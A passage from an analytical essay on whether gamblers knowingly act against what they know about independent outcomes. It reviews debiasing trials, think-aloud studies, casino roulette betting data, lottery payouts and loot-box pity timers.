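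The students could keep only their winnings beyond the first 30 credits, so a student with 30 credits or fewer would earn nothing by stopping and had nothing to lose by playing on. Anyone who believed the handout about the odds and wanted money should have continued, at least until they were ahead. Continuing to play after reading it therefore doesn't show that students acted against what they knew. The simulation may have shortened play by making the machine seem dull.

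Broussard and Wulfert later tested a simulation with 87 people who bought scratch cards, about half of them probable pathological gamblers. *Debiasing of gambling beliefs and behaviors using a digital gambling accelerator* (2019) reports that the simulation lowered people's ratings of both their chances of winning and their urge to gamble. Two and four weeks later, they also reported spending less on scratch cards than a control group reported. Yet when participants could use some of their $30 payment to buy real tickets right after the session, the simulation did not reduce purchases. Perhaps the effect took time to appear, or perhaps those who had seen the simulation wanted to report good news.

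These simulations give people experience instead of an explanation, like the 200 real tosses that Farmer and colleagues showed their participants. But people mainly learn from them that gamblers lose in the long run, and someone can accept that and still think a win is due after ten losses.

Armstrong, Rockloff and colleagues (2020), in *Training gamblers to re-think their gambling choices*, studied 94 regular gamblers who had all suffered some harm from gambling. Over several weeks, 46 of them answered multiple-choice questions about gambling fallacies and read an explanation of each answer, while the other 48 answered gambling trivia. Belief that they could predict outcomes fell by 4.4 points in the trained group and 2.3 in the trivia group. This was the only one of six belief measures on which the changes differed significantly between the groups, and only in a one-sided test. Average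 gambling time fell from 231 to 163 minutes a week in the trained group and from 223 to 190 in the trivia group, but chance could easily explain the difference between these declines. Neither group reported spending significantly less.

One explanation in this training could have encouraged the gambler's fallacy. It accompanied the answer that a slot machine with no jackpot for over a month is no better than one that paid out more recently, but it added that some machines can be set to pay out after a fixed number of spins. On such a machine, every losing spin would bring the jackpot closer, so a player who remembered this would have a reason to think a win was due.

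School lessons have produced similar results. *Mitigating Gambling-Related Harms in Children and Young People*, a review of prevention programmes, describes a Canadian trial with 374 pupils in which a one-hour session corrected misconceptions but had no effect on gambling.

Norway's state gambling company, Norsk Tipping, tested much shorter lessons on far more people. It randomly assigned new customers to a 49-second video, a three-question quiz or no lesson, and Arshad, Lakew and colleagues (2026) analysed the results for 18,981 customers in *Educational interventions for erroneous gambling beliefs among Norwegian online casino players*. One quiz question asked whether losing several times in a row makes a win more likely next time. Some customers could skip the lesson, while others had to complete it either before playing or after closing their first game.

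Arshad and colleagues measured expected loss, which shows the cost of people's gambling without the effect of luck. The median in the control group was 83.6 kroner in the first week after the lesson. It was about 2 kroner lower among customers assigned to a lesson, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 10 kroner lower to 5 higher. This makes a large effect unlikely, though only about 63 per cent of these customers finished their lesson, which would dilute any benefit.

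Requiring customers to finish a lesson had no consistent effect. Those who had to take the quiz before playing had a median expected loss 10 kroner lower than those who could skip it, but those who had to watch the video had one about 4 kroner higher. Arshad and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed, so the lessons may have taught customers nothing or covered something they already knew. Publishing the odds of loot boxes (video-game purchases with random contents) could fail for either reason too.

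### Reminders during play

Two experiments with students seem to suggest that reminders during play work better than a lesson beforehand, which is what we would expect if players are forgetting what they know. In the first, which Williams and Connolly describe, Steenbergh and colleagues warned students about mistaken gambling beliefs and the average loss. The students learned the material but were as likely to play roulette as students who were not warned.

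Floyd, Whelan and Meyers (2006), in *Use of warning messages to modify gambling beliefs and behavior*, taught some of their 120 participants about irrational beliefs and then showed them short messages on the subject while they played computerised roulette. The others learned about the history of roulette and saw no messages. The group that had the lesson and messages reported fewer irrational beliefs and took fewer risks. Participants played with imaginary money, which they later exchanged for raffle tickets. Because the same people received both the lesson and the messages, the experiment cannot show that the messages made the difference.

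In *Awareness of independence of events and erroneous perceptions while gambling* (2004), Benhsain, Taillefer and Ladouceur studied 31 occasional gamblers aged 20 to 64 and reminded some of them during play that events in the game were independent. Those players had fewer erroneous perceptions of the game than the others and were less motivated to keep playing.

The drop in motivation to keep playing is the more interesting result. Independence alone is no reason to leave an enjoyable game, but it removes one reason for staying, the belief that a win must be close. The reminder apparently made players keener to stop, as we would expect if some had been staying for that reason.

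Players who keep hearing that past results are useless can guess what the researchers want to hear, and may repeat the right answer and claim to have lost interest out of politeness. With only 31 people in the experiment, a few such players could have changed the result. Repeated messages might also make a game less fun, even for players who had not forgotten that past results are useless. Comparing how players bet after a losing run, with and without reminders, would be a better test than asking about their motivation.

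### The seventh toss or the first of a new set

Other researchers have changed how the same outcomes are presented without teaching people anything about chance. Roney and Trick (2003) showed people six coin tosses that ended in a run and had them bet on the next toss, which was the seventh in the same block for some people and the first of a new block for others.

When the toss continued the same block, 48 bets were on a reversal and 18 on a continuation. When it began a new block, 21 were on a reversal and 38 on a continuation. The share of bets against the run fell from 73 to 36 per cent, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Within a block, the average bet on a reversal was about 50 per cent larger than the average bet on a continuation, while in a new block the two were almost equal.

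The psychologist Christopher Roney and his colleague Nicole Sansone later tested the effect of a run that had just ended. *Gestalt approach and cognitive fallacies* (Choi, Kim and Son, 2025) describes an experiment in which two groups saw 12 coin tosses. The first eight were the same for both groups, and the last four were THHH for one and HHHT for the other. Both groups saw eight heads and four tails in total, but only the group whose tosses ended with three heads in a row showed the gambler's fallacy on the thirteenth toss.

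Choi and colleagues argue that the law of small numbers can't explain this, since the totals were the same. That is true of the simple version, in which people expect the totals to even out. But in Rabin and Vayanos's version, recent outcomes matter more. The earlier example used an expected reversal of 0.2, with each toss mattering half as much as the one after it. With those values, and with heads counted as +1 and tails as −1, the model gives heads a 34 per cent chance after THHH and about 51 per cent after HHHT. The model therefore predicts the difference that Roney and Sansone found, even if breaking the run has no special effect.

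The same model can't explain the effect of a new block, because both of Roney and Trick's groups had seen the same recent tosses. Choi and colleagues tried to repeat that experiment with 133 students and to extend it to people who expect runs to continue. Each student made eight predictions within a block of tosses and eight at the start of a new one. The researchers then sorted the students by their predictions within a block. The 32 who had mostly predicted reversals predicted a continuation 30 per cent of the time within a block and 50 per cent at the start of a new one. For the 65 who had mostly predicted continuations, the figures were 75 and 55 per cent. Choi and colleagues conclude that separating the tosses reduces both fallacies.

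However, random guessing would produce much the same pattern. If everyone guessed by flipping a coin, about a third would happen to predict mostly reversals within a set, averaging 31 per cent continuations, and another third would predict mostly continuations, averaging 69 per cent. In new sets, both groups would return to about 50 per cent, because only chance had separated them. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that chance may have put some students in the wrong group, but this problem affects their main result. Overall, the 133 students predicted a continuation about 57 per cent of the time within a set and 53 per cent in a new one, so on average they didn't commit the gambler's fallacy in either condition.

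When asked about the task, students agreed less strongly that earlier results were related to their prediction if the toss began a new set. Their average rating was 2.64 out of 5, compared with 2.98 otherwise. The difference is small, but it supports the original experiment's assumption that a break between sets makes earlier results seem less relevant.

The strength of the fallacy may also depend on whether people watch a sequence unfold or see it afterwards. In *The Role of Experience in the Gambler's Fallacy*, Gregory Barron and Stephen Leider had some participants predict roulette colours spin by spin and showed others the past results all at once. The fallacy was stronger among people who saw the results in real time, according to The Harvard Crimson's *HBS Prof Studies Gambler's Fallacy* (2008). A player who has sat through six blacks may therefore feel more strongly that red is due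 than a newcomer who reads the same results on a board.

### What ignorance and forgetting cannot explain

The difference between Roney and Trick's groups is hard to explain by ignorance alone. Someone who thought that a coin makes up for past heads should expect tails wherever the experimenter put the break between blocks, unless they also thought that each block has to balance separately, as if someone refilled Rabin's urn after each one. But few people would say that a coin's behaviour depends on how the experimenter numbered the tosses. More probably, the run affects people's bets through their sense of which tosses belong together, and that sense needn't match what they believe about coins.

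Forgetting doesn't fully explain the results either. A new block could remind people that each toss is independent, but people who remember that a coin is fair have no reason to prefer either side. In the new block, 38 of the 59 bets were on the streak continuing. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about four times in 100, so the break may have replaced an expectation that the streak would end with an expectation that it would continue.

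None of this shows that people knowingly followed a wrong intuition. The teaching experiments that recorded real gambling mostly measured how much people gambled, which can stay the same for many reasons. The grouping experiments measured the right kind of bet but not what each person thought the odds were. Roney and Trick's design would come close to providing a clear case if experimenters also asked people the chance of tails just before each bet and paid slightly less for tails after a run of heads. If someone answered "one half" in both layouts but accepted the lower payout to bet on tails only within a block, it would be hard to argue that they didn't know the odds or had forgotten them.

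## Gamblers observed at machines, roulette tables and lotteries

Gamblers in casinos, arcades and bars bet their own money, so a mistake can cost them far more than the fraction of a cent at stake in Bradley's experiment. Researchers can rarely interrupt them before each bet to ask what they think the odds are, so they have questioned players before and after a session, recorded what players say during it, or studied records of bets.

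### Before, during and after play

In *Gamblers' irrational thinking about chance events*, Sévigny and Ladouceur (2003) compared what people said about a video lottery terminal before and after playing it with how they behaved while playing. A video lottery terminal works much like a slot machine and produces random results. Sévigny and Ladouceur expected some players to describe the game as pure chance both before and after playing, but to behave irrationally during play. They report that most players switched off their rational beliefs while gambling, and that some switched them back on afterwards. They called this pattern double switching.

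Of the observations of gamblers, this one comes closest to showing a conflict between what people know and what they do. But the paper's abstract gives no counts for "most" and "some", and it doesn't specify which behaviour counted as irrational.

Some terminals have a button that lets players stop the reels. Brochu, Giroux and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Erroneous Beliefs Verbalized While Playing Online Poker* that such devices may contribute to double switching by giving players an impression of control. A player who presses the button may think that timing helps, or may know that it does nothing and enjoy pressing it anyway. Raising the stake because a win seems due would be better evidence of a mistaken belief, since it costs money. Calling a game pure chance doesn't show that players think its results are independent, because they may believe that chance evens itself out.

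The players who switched off their rational view and never returned to it had presumably changed their minds, so what they said afterwards agreed with what they had done. Nobody knows what the players who did return to it would have said in the middle of the game. They might have given the right answer and carried on playing, which would be acquiescence. Or they might have said that a win was due, which would mean their belief changed with the situation, as Rowbottom's account and Elga and Rayo's both allow. The word "switching" suggests the second possibility. If the word is accurate, these players weren't acting against a view they had in mind, and a reminder during play should help them, as it seemed to help the players in Benhsain and colleagues' experiment.

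Lambos and Delfabbro (2007), in *Numerical Reasoning Ability and Irrational Beliefs in Problem Gambling*, discuss a proposal that gamblers alternate between assessing the odds coolly and a "hot" state of absorption in the game, perhaps with a shift towards processing in the left half of the brain. They note that nobody has substantiated this. They also describe a simpler explanation, that people overestimate their control over an outcome when they badly want it. In one experiment, hungry people gambling for food were more likely to overestimate their control than well-fed people who saw the same series of results. Gamblers who urgently need to recover money may be in a similar position. On this explanation, wanting to win changes what players believe, and they bet according to the new belief.

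Emotion may also change how players bet without changing what they believe about the odds. Live Science's *Study: Gamblers Who Lose Bet More* describes research by Eduardo Andrade and Ganesh Iyer in which people planned to bet less after a loss but bet more once they had lost. A player can abandon such a plan and still know that the next spin is independent.

Some gambling that looks irrational may be experimentation. Ejova and Ohtsuka (2019), in *Erroneous gambling-related beliefs emerge from broader beliefs during problem-solving*, reviewed 40 studies and proposed that gamblers treat a game as a problem to solve, trying one strategy after another. People can try something without believing that it will work, as when someone who has lost their keys looks in the fridge. A lottery player may likewise try a strategy while still believing that the results are random.

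### Good at odds, wrong about machines

Lambos and Delfabbro found that people can know the odds and still have mistaken beliefs about gambling. They tested 135 adults in South Australia. Forty-four were probable pathological gamblers according to a standard questionnaire, 46 played just as often but fell below the questionnaire's threshold, and 45 rarely played. All the participants answered five questions about odds, including the chance of two heads from two coins and the average loss (A$2.60) from putting A$20 through a machine that returns 87 per cent. They also rated their agreement with 17 mistaken beliefs about poker machines (slot machines), such as the belief that players should avoid machines that have recently paid out.

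The pathological gamblers agreed with the mistaken beliefs more than the other regular players did, but they knew the odds just as well. Lambos and Delfabbro found that knowledge of odds and skill with numbers explained none of the differences in belief after they allowed for education, experience and the severity of gambling problems. The Bayesian analysis in *Gambling-Specific Cognitions Are Not Associated With Either Abstract or Probabilistic Reasoning* mostly provided evidence against a link, rather than merely failing to find one. Lambos and Delfabbro also cite a survey of more than 900 adolescents in which the problem gamblers were more accurate than the others about coin tosses, but overestimated the role of skill in games of chance.

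These results don't establish that problem gamblers know one thing and believe another, because none of Lambos and Delfabbro's five questions was about whether a machine's next result depends on its earlier ones. Someone who thinks that machines pay out in cycles can correctly give A$2.60 as the average loss and still avoid a machine that has just paid out, without any contradiction. Most people's agreement with the mistaken beliefs was also fairly weak, and they filled in the questionnaire away from any machine.

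Lambos and Delfabbro suggest that gamblers choose which parts of their knowledge to apply. That may be right, but many gamblers may also never have thought of a poker machine as being like a coin.

### Thinking aloud

Researchers have used the think-aloud method to find out what players think at the machine, as Gaboury and Ladouceur did in a much-cited 1989 study. Players say whatever comes to mind as they gamble, without censoring or justifying it. The researchers record and transcribe the speech, divide it into separate remarks and sort these into categories such as rational, irrational and purely descriptive.

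Lambos and Delfabbro put the proportion of irrational remarks in these studies at over 70 per cent. Moodie (2007), in *An exploratory investigation into the erroneous cognitions*, gives a range of 75 to 86 per cent for three studies, including Gaboury and Ladouceur's, but only for what players said about strategy.

Such remarks are less clear as evidence of what players believe. Moodie gives "I haven't won for a while, so I must be due a win" as an example of the kind that researchers class as irrational. A player may mean this as a prediction, but people say much the same thing about buses or sunny weekends to cheer themselves up or amuse listeners. Players who know that a researcher wants them to keep talking may also say it to fill a silence.

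The categories can also be odd. In 1994 the psychologist Mark Griffiths used a scheme that classed swearing as rational but swearing at the machine as irrational. Moodie objects that neither label makes sense and that researchers never gave players a chance to explain themselves.

Moodie therefore recorded ten people gambling in a Glasgow arcade, five of them pathological gamblers, and interviewed them at least four weeks later about what they had said. They played fruit machines, the British version of slot machines, for about 100 minutes on average, much longer than in most earlier studies. They made 2,814 remarks in total, most of which simply described the game.

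Players made an average of 22.2 remarks that Moodie classed as mistaken and 13.5 that showed a sound understanding of the game. The mistaken remarks were about 8 per cent of everything the players said, but about 62 per cent if remarks that were neither mistaken nor sound are left out, which is closer to the older results. Whether players look rarely or usually irrational therefore depends on which remarks are counted.

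About a quarter of the mistaken remarks showed a misunderstanding of probability, the category that would include "I must be due". There was roughly one such remark every 19 minutes of play. These figures are uncertain because when a second person categorised a tenth of the remarks, their labels matched the originals only 45 per cent of the time. Moodie put this down to the second person's unfamiliarity with fruit machines and kept the original labels.

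### What the players said they had meant

In the interviews, Moodie asked the players about 106 mistaken remarks and questionnaire answers, and judged that they had adequate explanations for 68. One player, who had said that something about a machine "doesn't like me", laughed at the idea that they had meant it had feelings. Another had made 23 remarks that treated the machine as a person, and 22 of them were "Come on machine".

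Questionnaires were open to similar misreadings. Two pathological gamblers strongly agreed that they could get their losses back. When Moodie asked about this, they said they had been thinking of a single session, in which a player can recover the original stake. When asked about their lifetime losses, both said they would never recover them.

But the players gave these explanations weeks after they had played. If gamblers switch off their rational beliefs at the machine and switch them on again later, an interviewer should expect to hear sensible explanations. A player who said in the arcade that a win was due, and believed it, could sincerely call the remark a figure of speech a month later. Double switching and harmless talk would lead to the same answers in an interview, so researchers could distinguish them only by asking players about a remark when they made it.

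It is also unclear whether the remarks were false. Moodie points out that skill and knowledge can affect the results on British fruit machines, unlike on Canadian, American or Australian ones. In an earlier experiment by Moodie and Finnigan, 21 frequent players, 21 infrequent players and 21 people who didn't gamble started with the same amount of money. The frequent players won the most and the non-gamblers the least. Many of the predictions that players made in the Glasgow arcade were accurate, so someone who says that such a machine is due may have learned how it works.

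All five pathological gamblers told Moodie that they would never win back what they had lost, but they kept playing. Most of them said that they gambled out of addiction or impulse, or to escape from boredom and other problems. Their continued play doesn't necessarily conflict with what they knew, because someone who isn't playing to make money can expect to lose and carry on without acting as though a win were due.

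### Remarks from people with no habit to explain

People who don't gamble also make remarks like these. In *Non-problem gamblers show the same cognitive distortions while playing slot machines*, Krébesz, Ötvös and Fekete (2023) had 14 graduates with no history of gambling think aloud during 90 spins of a simulated slot machine. The researchers classed 244 remarks as distorted. The gambler's fallacy was the most common type, with 57 remarks, about four per participant.

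The number of distorted remarks fell from 111 in the first 30 spins to 40 in the last 30. Krébesz and colleagues suggest that people without a gambling problem quickly correct such thoughts. But the participants were playing for imaginary credits in a university office, in sessions of an hour or more, and may have run out of things to say.

Some remarks sounded more like curiosity than conviction. One participant wondered whether they could work out when to press the stop button, then added that there might be no pattern to find. The researchers classed such remarks as an illusion of control, but accepted that these participants were trying to understand how the machine worked, which is the sort of problem-solving Ejova and Ohtsuka describe. The attempt was also reasonable, because the researchers had programmed every result in advance.

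Brochu and colleagues' poker study is an even clearer case in which a suspicious player could be right. They recorded 30 men thinking aloud during an online tournament: ten with no gambling problem, ten at risk of one and ten with one. The at-risk and problem gamblers attributed more of the results to ability, and even denied that chance played a part. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, similar players had blamed their losses on cheating opponents and cards that were not random. In the tournament, the opponents were research assistants and the researchers had chosen all the cards beforehand, so any player who suspected the game was rigged would have been right.

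### Eighteen hours of roulette

Records of bets show what players did but not what they thought. For *Biases in casino betting*, Sundali and Croson (2006) obtained 18 hours of overhead security video of the betting layout at a roulette table in a large casino in Reno, Nevada, recorded over three days in July 1998. An assistant identified players by their chip colour, their place at the table and details such as jewellery and tattoos, and noted which numbers 139 players bet on over 904 spins.

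Sundali and Croson then examined whether each player's choices depended on how often a number had come up since that player sat down. They controlled for favourite numbers and for the habit of leaving a winning chip in place because moving it seems unlucky. Of the 93 players who had placed enough bets to give a usable estimate, 48 tended to avoid numbers that had come up more than expected, and 45 tended to favour them.

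The tendency was statistically significant for 19 of the players who avoided such numbers and 20 of those who favoured them. Chance alone would produce only two or three significant results in each direction. So past results apparently influenced many players, but in opposite ways. Adding all the bets together could hide this, since the two groups would largely cancel out.

Sundali and Croson's way of counting bets may have exaggerated how many of these tendencies were real. A player can bet on four numbers at once by putting one chip on the corner where they meet, and the study counted this as four bets. A few such chips could make a chance pattern look reliable.

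Even if the tendencies were real, they cost the players nothing extra, because practically every bet on this double-zero wheel lost the same 5.26 per cent of the stake on average. Players who understood independence could have moved to fresh numbers for variety or returned to recent ones because those numbers came easily to mind.

Boredom probably does not fully explain why players avoid recent results. Sundali and Croson cite laboratory experiments by Gal and Baron (1996) in which people who were asked how best to maximise their earnings answered with gambler's fallacy reasoning. But people who give that answer believe it, so they are not acting against what they know. The casino did not let Sundali and Croson speak to its players, so nobody knows how many of the 48 would have answered the same way.

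### More numbers after a win

A player who covers more numbers usually stakes more, and that does cost something. At a dollar a chip, five extra chips add about 26 cents to the expected loss on a spin. Sixty-two of the players covered more numbers on average after a win than after a loss, while 32 did not. (The other 45 left after one spin, or never had both a win and a loss.)

Covering more numbers after a win suggests a hot-hand belief, but a player who has just won also has more chips and may feel freer with the casino's money than with their own. Sundali and Croson also couldn't see from the camera angle how many chips players put on each number, so a player who covered more numbers could have made smaller bets and staked no more than before.

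Players' reactions to recent numbers were closely related to how many numbers they bet on after winning. Of the 89 players Sundali and Croson could classify on both habits, 42 avoided recent numbers and bet on more numbers after winning, while 32 favoured recent numbers and bet on fewer after winning. The remaining 15 had one of the other two combinations.

Sundali and Croson suggest that players in the larger group thought of roulette as a game of skill. Such players would believe they could work out which numbers were due, and would take a win as evidence that they were right. If so, they didn't believe in independence while they were betting. The relationship is hard to explain if players moved to new numbers only for variety, since that gives no reason to bet on more numbers after a win. Sundali and Croson admit that their explanation is a guess, because they had no information about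 the players' beliefs or personalities.

This analysis leaves out bets on red and black because individual players made too few of them. A companion paper, Croson and Sundali (2005), uses the same videos to examine those bets for all players combined. The combined data can show whether players as a group favored red or black after a run of black, but not whether any particular person who bet on red knew that red was no more likely than before.

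Earlier observers of casinos saw a similar mixture. According to Sundali and Croson, the sociologist Oldman (1974) found that roulette players considered an outcome due either because it had not come up for some time or because of how things were "running". The Spectator had described the same two beliefs a century earlier. Keren and Wagenaar (1985) studied 47 blackjack players and found that 14 raised their bets after winning and lowered them after losing, while 11 did the opposite. But successive blackjack hands aren't independent, because they can be dealt from the same cards without replacement. The 11 may also have been chasing their losses.

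### Lottery numbers and shared prizes

In lotteries, the gambler's fallacy seems to be the more common of the two errors. Ejova and Ohtsuka report that Clotfelter and Cook (1993) and Terrell (1994) studied two American lotteries and found that people were less likely to choose numbers that had recently won. Fong, So and Law (2016) found something similar in Cussec, a Chinese dice game that offers a bet like red or black in roulette.

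Whether avoiding a recent winning number costs a player money depends on how the lottery pays. If players choose one of 1,000 numbers and a winning one-dollar ticket always pays $500, every ticket is worth 50 cents on average, so neither avoiding nor playing yesterday's number changes a player's expected winnings.

Now suppose that the lottery instead puts half its takings into a pool and divides this equally among the winning tickets, a system known as pari-mutuel betting. If it sells 100,000 tickets, the pool is $50,000. With 100 tickets on each number, a winner still receives $500. But if players avoid yesterday's number, so that it has only 70 tickets, each of those will pay about $714 if the number comes up again. A ticket on yesterday's number is then worth

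1/1,000 × $50,000/70 ≈ $0.71

while a ticket on any other number is still worth about 50 cents. By avoiding yesterday's number, a player gives up about 21 cents for every dollar spent. If fewer than 50 tickets were on it, buying one would even be profitable on average.

Avoiding yesterday's number looks like a costly choice, but players may not know about the cost. They can see it only if they realise that other people are avoiding the number too. A player who knows that the draws are independent, but has never thought about what other players do, has no reason to prefer any number. They may drop yesterday's number on a whim and give up 21 cents without knowing it.

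When winners share a prize pool, avoiding recent winning numbers can even be reasonable. A player who believes, perhaps wrongly, that many others copy the latest winning number would expect it to pay less than other numbers, and could avoid it for that reason without thinking it less likely to come up. In a game with fixed prizes, this reason disappears, but avoiding the number also doesn't lower the player's expected winnings.

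Ticket totals also combine the choices of many people. Some may play the same number for years and stop once it wins. Others may choose a new number every day and avoid the last winner because they think it is less likely to win again. Both groups would reduce the number of tickets on a recent winner, but only the second is clearly committing the gambler's fallacy.

### Asking and recording the same players

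Records of bets and lottery tickets show how people gambled, but not whether they knew that outcomes were independent. Think-aloud studies record what gamblers say as they play, but researchers dispute how well this reflects what they believe. Sundali and Croson proposed questioning gamblers directly and then observing how they bet, but thought that this would require "extreme cooperation from a casino".

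An online gambling company could more easily test whether people know that outcomes are independent and still bet as if they were not. Norsk Tipping already asked some of its new customers whether several losses in a row make a win more likely, and it had records of their later losses. It could also ask a few customers during a losing run to state their chance of winning, just before they choose their next stake. If some of them regularly gave the right answer and then raised the stake, the company would still have to rule out loss chasing, perhaps by offering two bets and paying slightly less on the one that seems due.

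## Loot boxes: players' beliefs, published odds and guaranteed prizes

A losing run at roulette doesn't make a win more likely, but in some video games, each loot box a player buys without finding the prize brings a guaranteed one closer. A loot-box player who thinks a prize is due may therefore be right.

### How a loot box draws its contents

The simplest kind of loot box is a lottery with fixed odds. When a player opens one, the game generates a random number and looks it up in a table of prizes. If the numbers run from 1 to 100 and only 100 gives a rare sword, each box has a 1 per cent chance of containing the sword. Most boxes hold something the player doesn't want, which is why Leon Xiao, who studies loot box regulation, says players usually "lose".

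Players often pay in a currency that exists only inside the game. Amano and Simonov (2024), in *What Makes Players Pay?*, studied a Japanese puzzle game in which a box normally cost five coins. Players could earn coins by playing or buy them for about $0.60 to $1.20 each, so a box cost roughly $3 to $6 if they bought the coins. Most boxes contained a character who helped the player win, and the rarer characters were stronger.

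Suppose a player wants the sword and the draws are independent. The chance that 100 boxes in a row all fail to contain it is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so more than a third of the players who open 100 boxes will still not have the sword. The next box has the same 1 per cent chance as the first. A player who has failed 100 times will need another 100 boxes on average, exactly as many as someone who is just starting. In this game, anyone who thinks the 101st box is a better bet than the first is committing the gambler's fallacy.

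### When a prize really is due

According to *Gacha Game* (2022), a theoretical paper on how companies price such lotteries, early games kept both the price and the chance of winning constant. In 2016 the Japanese game Granblue Fantasy introduced a guaranteed prize after 300 purchases, and most later games of its type copied the idea. English-speaking players use the term "pity timer" for any rule that raises the chance of a rare item, or guarantees it, after a set number of failures.

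Suppose the game with the sword adds a guarantee on the 90th box. About 41 per cent of players will fail 89 times in a row, and their next box is certain to contain the sword.

| Failures so far | Chance in the next box, no guarantee | Average boxes still needed, no guarantee | Chance in the next box, guarantee on the 90th | Average boxes still needed, guarantee on the 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
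| 0 | 1% | 100 | 1% | 59.5 |
| 50 | 1% | 100 | 1% | 33.1 |
| 80 | 1% | 100 | 1% | 9.6 |
| 89 | 1% | 100 | 100% | 1 |

After 50 failures, a player can correctly say that the sword is getting closer, because the average number of boxes still needed has fallen from about 60 to 33. It would be wrong, though, to say that the 51st box is more likely to contain the sword than the first was. Both claims would be true if the timer instead raised the chance a little after each failure. A player who says only "I'm due" could mean either claim.

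Xiao, Fraser and Newall (2022), in *Opening Pandora's Loot Box*, explain that the odds return to their starting level once the player receives the guaranteed item. If the timer raises the chance gradually, the hot-hand belief is particularly misleading, because a player who has just won and feels lucky faces the worst odds in the cycle.

A guarantee can also make it sensible to keep spending after a run of losses. Suppose a box costs $2 and a player would pay $100 for the sword but wants nothing else. Without a guarantee, each box is worth $1 to this player on average, so buying one is always a bad deal. With the guarantee, getting the sword costs about $119 on average from the beginning, which is still too much. But the expected remaining cost falls with each failure. It drops below $100 after 22 failures and to about $66 after 50, so a player who has come that far should carry on. Buying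 more boxes after losing $100 looks like loss chasing, but this player is continuing because the guarantee is now closer, not to win the money back.

Players don't always know whether a game has a pity timer. The makers of Hearthstone, an online card game, kept theirs secret. Suppose a player has failed 89 times and thinks there is one chance in five that the game guarantees the sword on the 90th box. The player should put the chance of finding it in the next box at

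0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 ≈ 0.21

The 89 failures don't change the one-in-five suspicion that there is a guarantee, because they are equally likely with or without one. This is Dorst's argument about people who are unsure how a process works, and it is much more convincing here than at a roulette table. Xiao and colleagues report that more than half of the top-earning iPhone games in China have pity timers, so players there have good reason to suspect one.

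To show that a player is mistaken, one therefore has to establish the game's rule, what the player knows about it, and how many boxes the player has opened since the last prize.

In a survey of 879 players in mainland China, Xiao and colleagues found that 93 per cent of those who had bought loot boxes in the past year already knew about pity timers, and 87 per cent thought it appropriate for companies to use them. But players may end up paying for the guarantee. According to the calculations in *Gacha Game*, a seller who gives the item away at the end does best by charging more for the earlier boxes and making each less likely to contain it. This kind of guarantee achieves 90 per cent of the extra profit that the best possible pricing scheme would bring.

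### What the questionnaires measure

Several surveys have asked loot-box players about their beliefs using the Gambling Related Cognitions Scale, which Raylu and Oei published in 2004. Respondents rate 23 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements fall into five groups: illusion of control, predictive control, biased interpretation of wins and losses, expected benefits of gambling, and inability to stop.

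Predictive control is the part closest to the gambler's fallacy, and *Do problematic gamblers and loot boxers share similar fallacies of thought?* (2024), a Spanish survey, treats the two as the same. But people might agree with one statement in that part, "I have some control over predicting my gambling wins", because they trust their hunches or think a brighter-looking box is luckier, without believing that losses make a win more likely.

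The Spanish paper also counts the hot-hand belief as part of the gambler's fallacy. Its example is a player of the football game FIFA who has opened several packs without finding a highly rated footballer and thinks one must be close. After finding one, the player feels "on a roll" and expects another. If both expectations count towards predictive control, you can't tell from a high score whether someone expects losses to continue or to end.

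Pity timers create a further problem. A player who has counted 89 failures and knows that the 90th box is guaranteed to contain the prize can be certain that the next box will win. If the statement were reworded for loot boxes, this player would be right to agree with it, but the scale would record the answer as a distorted belief.

The Spanish survey of 279 people compared four groups: 41 problem gamblers who had received treatment but had gambled again in the past year, 64 people who bought loot boxes, 104 who opened only free ones, and 70 who gambled without serious problems and had never played video games. The gamblers answered the original scale, and the loot-box users answered a version reworded to be about loot boxes.

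The buyers and the free openers did not differ significantly from the problem gamblers on predictive control, and all three groups scored higher than the other gamblers. The result was the same when the researchers excluded everyone who both gambled and used loot boxes, which left 28 problem gamblers and 95 loot-box users.

This is weaker evidence of a shared fallacy than it seems. The survey included so few problem gamblers that it could easily have missed a real difference, and treatment may have lowered their scores. The researchers recruited most of the loot-box users through competitive gaming teams, whose members may be used to thinking they can anticipate results. The 70 non-problem gamblers were university students. Buyers also didn't score significantly higher than people who only opened free boxes.

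Close, Spicer and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 1*, surveyed many more people: 1,495 British players who bought loot boxes and 1,223 who bought only non-random game content. Loot box buyers with higher total scores on the gambling scale tended to spend more on loot boxes, but the correlation was only 0.13. If two buyers differed in both score and spending, the one with the higher score would be the bigger spender roughly 57 times in 100.

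Mistaken beliefs about chance may not fully explain even this small correlation. Scores also correlated with spending, at 0.07, among players who bought only non-random content, which they could see before buying. The difference between the two correlations was too small to be reliable.

Scores correlated more strongly (0.21) with an index of risky loot-box use that includes statements such as "once I open a loot box, I often feel compelled to open another". But the total score on the gambling scale includes the part about being unable to stop, so some of this correlation probably comes from asking similar questions twice. Brooks and Clark reported a link between the scale and risky loot-box use in 2019, and the same problem could affect their result.

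None of these surveys tested whether players knew that the draws were independent, or whether the draws in their games were in fact independent. To do that, researchers would have had to ask players about the next box in a particular game after a particular number of failures.

### The reasons players give

Interviews suggest that some players think the odds are stacked against them. This was a common theme in *What's in the box?*, a study of British players' experiences. One player compared loot boxes to gambling and said that "the house always wins".

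Knowing this is different from knowing that outcomes are independent. As in the gambling simulations, a player can accept that the house wins in the long run and still think that a prize is due. The same players also spoke of spending more and more on items they wanted. Buying something at a bad price because one wants it is consistent with knowing that the price is bad.

In interviews for a report by GambleAware, a British charity that works to reduce gambling harm, players described a fear of missing out. Some didn't want to miss the shared experience of opening boxes, while others worried about missing a promotion or an item that would soon be unavailable. The report also describes sales techniques such as giving away a box and then charging the player to open it. A player who buys ten boxes on the last day of an offer could just as easily be responding to the deadline as expecting a losing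 run to end.

Close and colleagues turned the reasons from earlier interviews into a 23-item questionnaire. Scores correlated at 0.28 with spending on loot boxes, about twice as strongly as scores on the gambling scale did. The reasons most closely related to spending were the excitement of opening boxes, distraction or compulsion, fear of missing out, and the chance to resell items. But people who spend a lot may give more reasons for it afterwards, so the correlation doesn't prove that these reasons caused the spending.

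### Do published odds change what players spend?

China requires game companies to publish the odds of their loot boxes. This should help players who buy because they overestimate their chances, but not those who buy for the excitement or because an offer is about to end.

In Xiao and colleagues' Chinese survey, 362 of the 428 loot-box buyers had seen published odds. Of these, about 72 per cent said the odds had not affected their purchases, 19 per cent said they had bought fewer boxes as a result, and 8 per cent said they had bought more. Published odds could lead a player to buy more if they were better than the player had guessed, for example one in a hundred rather than one in a thousand.

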